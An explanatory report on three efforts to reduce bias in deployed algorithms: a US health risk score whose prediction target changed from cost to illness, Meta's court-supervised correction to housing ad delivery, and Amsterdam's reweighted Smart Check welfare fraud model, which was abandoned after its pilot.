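At least three redesigns have published measurements of how the system treated people before and after. The maker of a US health algorithm tested a new prediction target, Meta added a correction to its delivery of housing ads, and Amsterdam adjusted the training data of a new welfare fraud model before abandoning the model.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

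US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to decide which patients need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. At the hospital it studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th case by case.

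The researchers had far more access than most external auditors. They had the software's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, as well as the patients' later costs and illnesses. They also knew the target the manufacturer had chosen. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis.

The software did not receive patients' race, yet among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This gap arose because the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. Its cost predictions were about equally good for both races. At the median score, for example, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients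 cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The finding leads to a fairness requirement that patients with the same score be equally ill on average, whatever their race. It serves patients only if the sickest benefit most from the programme, which both the researchers and the industry assumed.

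### What the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% means

The paper's best-known result is that the share of Black patients among those who qualify automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have this effect. It is an easy mistake to make, because the paper's summary says only that "remedying this disparity" would produce the rise. The figure actually comes from a simulation in which nobody retrained the software:

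1. The researchers started with the patients whose existing scores were above the 97th percentile.
2. They replaced a White patient above the line with a sicker Black patient from below it.
3. They repeated this until the next White patient above the line was as ill as the next Black patient below it.

The simulation used the number of chronic conditions patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. It also added only Black patients, so a White patient just below the cutoff was excluded however ill they were. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the size of the gap, and a better model would probably not reach it.

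In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same patients but gave each a different target to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Target | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
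| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, so whether it was less accurate depends on what the programme is for. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), which uses data from this study, reports evidence that the original algorithm's unequal impact could be reduced without making its predictions less accurate.

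Doctors corrected little of the problem when they reviewed the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%.

### The test with the manufacturer

When the researchers shared their results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the software's target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping its inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

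This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, since little else changed. But the 84% was measured on past records, so it does not show a change in who received care. When the paper came out, including the new target in the product was still only a goal.

A hospital without good health records may have nothing better to predict than cost. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) finds that in this situation, leaving out some inputs can make a model fairer and more accurate about illness. This is because an input can be good at predicting cost for reasons unrelated to illness. For example, a patient who lives far from a hospital may cost less because they go less often, and a model that uses distance will give them a lower score.

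Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic records based on the hospital's data to locate the commercial score's errors. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. In a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low on average. This group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Black patients were therefore disadvantaged partly because a larger share of them were in a group whose illness the score understated for both races. Within the group, the underestimate was also 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients than for White patients. Raising every score in the group by the same amount would have left that gap in place.

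### Meta's correction to housing ads

Ali and colleagues found in a 2019 experiment that Facebook's own software could skew an ad's audience. The US housing department investigated the company and charged it with discrimination, and the Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022. The court approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing law. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which corrects the delivery of housing ads while they run.

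Under the settlement, Meta compares an ad's actual audience with its *eligible audience*, the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. It calculates each group's share of the views in both audiences, adds up the differences and halves the total to get the *variance*. For example, if men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's views, but a particular ad gets 40% of its views from men and 60% from women, the variance is 10%.

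The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. The Justice Department announced that Meta would have to meet them in stages, under court oversight until June 27, 2026. The full targets set the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

| Limit on the variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
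| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

This requirement is much more complete than the advice on Rotterdam's model. It specifies the groups, the measure and the limits, and a court could enforce it.

Meta's system adjusts advertisers' bids in the auctions that decide which ad a person sees. It regularly measures the mix of sex and race in the audience an ad has reached, then raises or lowers the bids to bring that mix closer to the eligible audience's. The part that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's race or sex. To calculate the audience totals, Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The method works without identifying why an ad's audience is skewed, which outside experiments had only partly explained.

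### Outside tests of the correction

Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads with and without the correction, and used 18 pairs to test its effect on race. Without the correction, the variance was above 10% in every pair. With it, the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without the correction in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

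The result for race is weaker than it looks. Outsiders cannot see the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. Corrected ads will tend to be close to their own average even if that average is wrong. Still, the test shows that the correction made the audiences of very different ads, such as golf and hair product ads, much more alike.

On average, the correction also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. The ad for a hair product normally reached more Black users and more women. In four of its six comparisons, the correction reduced the number of people who saw the ad in both groups. Researchers call this *levelling down*, because the gap narrows without either group gaining.

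Meta could level down and still comply, because the targets count views, not people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal shares of views from men and women. The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave the largest ones uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, but the wording of the targets allows it. The forensic standard that Jin and colleagues examined similarly allows weak validation.

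Ad delivery can be made fairer without reaching fewer people. The researchers also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the large majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers could seldom do this themselves because they rarely know their audience's race, and the settlement stops Meta from offering housing advertisers such targeting. But Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes.

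Meta has voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, for which it has no binding targets. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad without any correction, its audience was 60% to 65% Black. That share fell to 43% to 44% when they labelled the ad as housing, but only to 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. The legal targets for housing ads probably explain much of the difference.

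Guidehouse, the consultancy that Meta pays as official reviewer, could not have found these problems from the data it received. It checked how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race and calculated the variance. It ran no ads of its own and worked from totals that Meta supplied, which covered views but not the number of people reached or the cost to advertisers.

### Amsterdam's attempt to improve on caseworkers

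In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to take over caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. It was a new model, not a repair of one that auditors had found unfair. Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and could send it to investigators, who might demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and avoid bias.

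The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier applications and benefits, and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcode. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that lets people see how each input contributes to a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One official then had to confirm that a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

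Amsterdam took more care than Rotterdam had, but it too trained its model on past investigations, so it ran the same risk of learning old biases. More than half of its 3,400 training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the city to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that screening everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with it.

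### How the choice of measure changed the gap

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
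| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also practical because a city can calculate it by checking only the people it flags.

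But using false positive share made the gap look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By false positive rate, which covers only applicants who did not warrant investigation, they were 70% more likely. The gaps differ because a larger proportion of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation; the figures imply about 60%, against 47% of Dutch applicants. Even if the city had met its own standard by cutting the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 25.86% for Dutch applicants.

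The implied rates of 60% and 47% are also far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged. The sample probably had an unusually high share of problem cases, so its rates may not apply to ordinary applicants.

The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

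### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities by *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. For example, suppose the data contain 100 people of each kind, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western cases have the label "investigation worthy". The developer can make both groups look 50% worthy with these weights:

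| | Investigation worthy | Not investigation worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |

The model never receives anyone's nationality, but it now has less to gain from inputs that carry information about it.

Reweighting gave people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost the same false positive share on the old applications. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants also grew, and the city had not tested for that.

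Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. The city could have tested a few such combinations, but with 3,400 training cases, many groups would have been too small to measure.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but mostly increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more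 likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging applicants was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The city may have corrected for a pattern in its old cases that was weaker or absent among the new applicants, which would have made the correction too large.

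Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half the applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. Women's risk would be 22% higher, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points would be within the margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of men, and women's risk were again 22% higher, the gap would be well outside the margin. Either way, the pilot gave the city no grounds to say that the model was fair.

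In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the whole project ended in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The register entry lists Smart Check as out of use. It omits the pilot's results and still describes Smart Check as more effective than caseworkers and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic.

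Outsiders know the group figures because the city ran the reporters' tests on its own records and returned totals. The city also repeated parts of its earlier analysis for the reporters, but could not fully reproduce the results. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. The conclusions were the same, and the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But a city that can't reproduce its baseline will struggle to prove that a later version is fairer. Saving the data split, the code and the exact model for every published test would prevent this problem.

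### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

An imperfect system generally can't close every gap between groups whose true rates differ, but if all its gaps are larger than they need to be, a redesign can reduce them all. Lighthouse Reports' conclusion from the reweighting, that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, is therefore too strong.

For example, suppose better information allowed Smart Check's first model to keep all its correct flags but cut its wrong flags to 8 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 6 in every 100 Dutch applicants.

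| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | With fewer wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 3.9 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |

All four gaps shrink. Trade-offs are more likely when a redesign moves flags from one group to another without making the model more accurate.

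Choosing a better prediction target can help one group without hurting another. Using the synthetic health records, Modenesi and colleagues trained one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions. The cost model understated Black patients' conditions by about 0.6 more than White patients', and it overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The conditions model reduced the racial gap to 0.13 and had no detectable gap between the sexes, although nobody had adjusted it for race or sex.

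### Comparing the redesigns

| Response | Who found the fault | Requirement | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target (health algorithm) | Academics with a hospital's records | Patients with equal scores are equally ill | 84% fewer excess conditions, on past records |
| Constrain the output (Meta) | The housing department, and academics who bought ads | Most housing ads reach an audience close to the eligible one | Variance by race under 10% in test ads, which reached about 10% fewer people |
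| Reweight the data (Smart Check) | The city's own analysts | Equal false positive shares | Gap by nationality nearly closed on old applications, then reversed in live use |
| Abandon the tool (Smart Check) | The city, in its live pilot | The same | Caseworkers resumed the screening |

Some of these redesigns were tested more rigorously than others. The health algorithm's new target was never tested on new patients. Smart Check also looked successful before its pilot, and if Amsterdam had stopped at that stage, it could have reported that it had fixed the bias.

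Changing the target is the most convincing repair because it removes a cause the researchers had identified. It requires access to the target and a better measure to replace it with. The hospital had records of how ill patients were, regardless of what their care had cost. Amsterdam had only its own officials' judgments of which applications deserved investigation. A large set of random checks, judged by people who had not seen the caseworker's opinion, might have given it a better target.

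Meta's correction can work even if the cause of an imbalance is unknown. It keeps measuring the audience and adjusting while an ad runs, for example by showing the ad to a few more men in the next hour. Amsterdam set its model's weights before the pilot, so the model could not adjust when the new applicants differed from the old ones. But a benefits agency could not simply copy Meta's method. If it adjusted its flags to balance the totals, it might investigate someone because of how many people of another nationality it had already flagged, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

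Abandoning a tool protects people from its errors but returns them to the process it would have replaced. Rotterdam also withdrew its fraud model after failing to remove the bias. In Amsterdam, screening went back to the same group of caseworkers whose decisions had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that this choice also led to biased results. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

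Stopping Smart Check was still reasonable, even if its bias was partly chance, because it was no better than the caseworkers at its main task and increased the number of investigations. But the city had already shown that it could measure wrongful flags by caseworkers, so it could apply the same fairness requirement and regular tests to them. It could also have caseworkers review a sample of applications with names and nationalities removed to see whether the gaps narrow.
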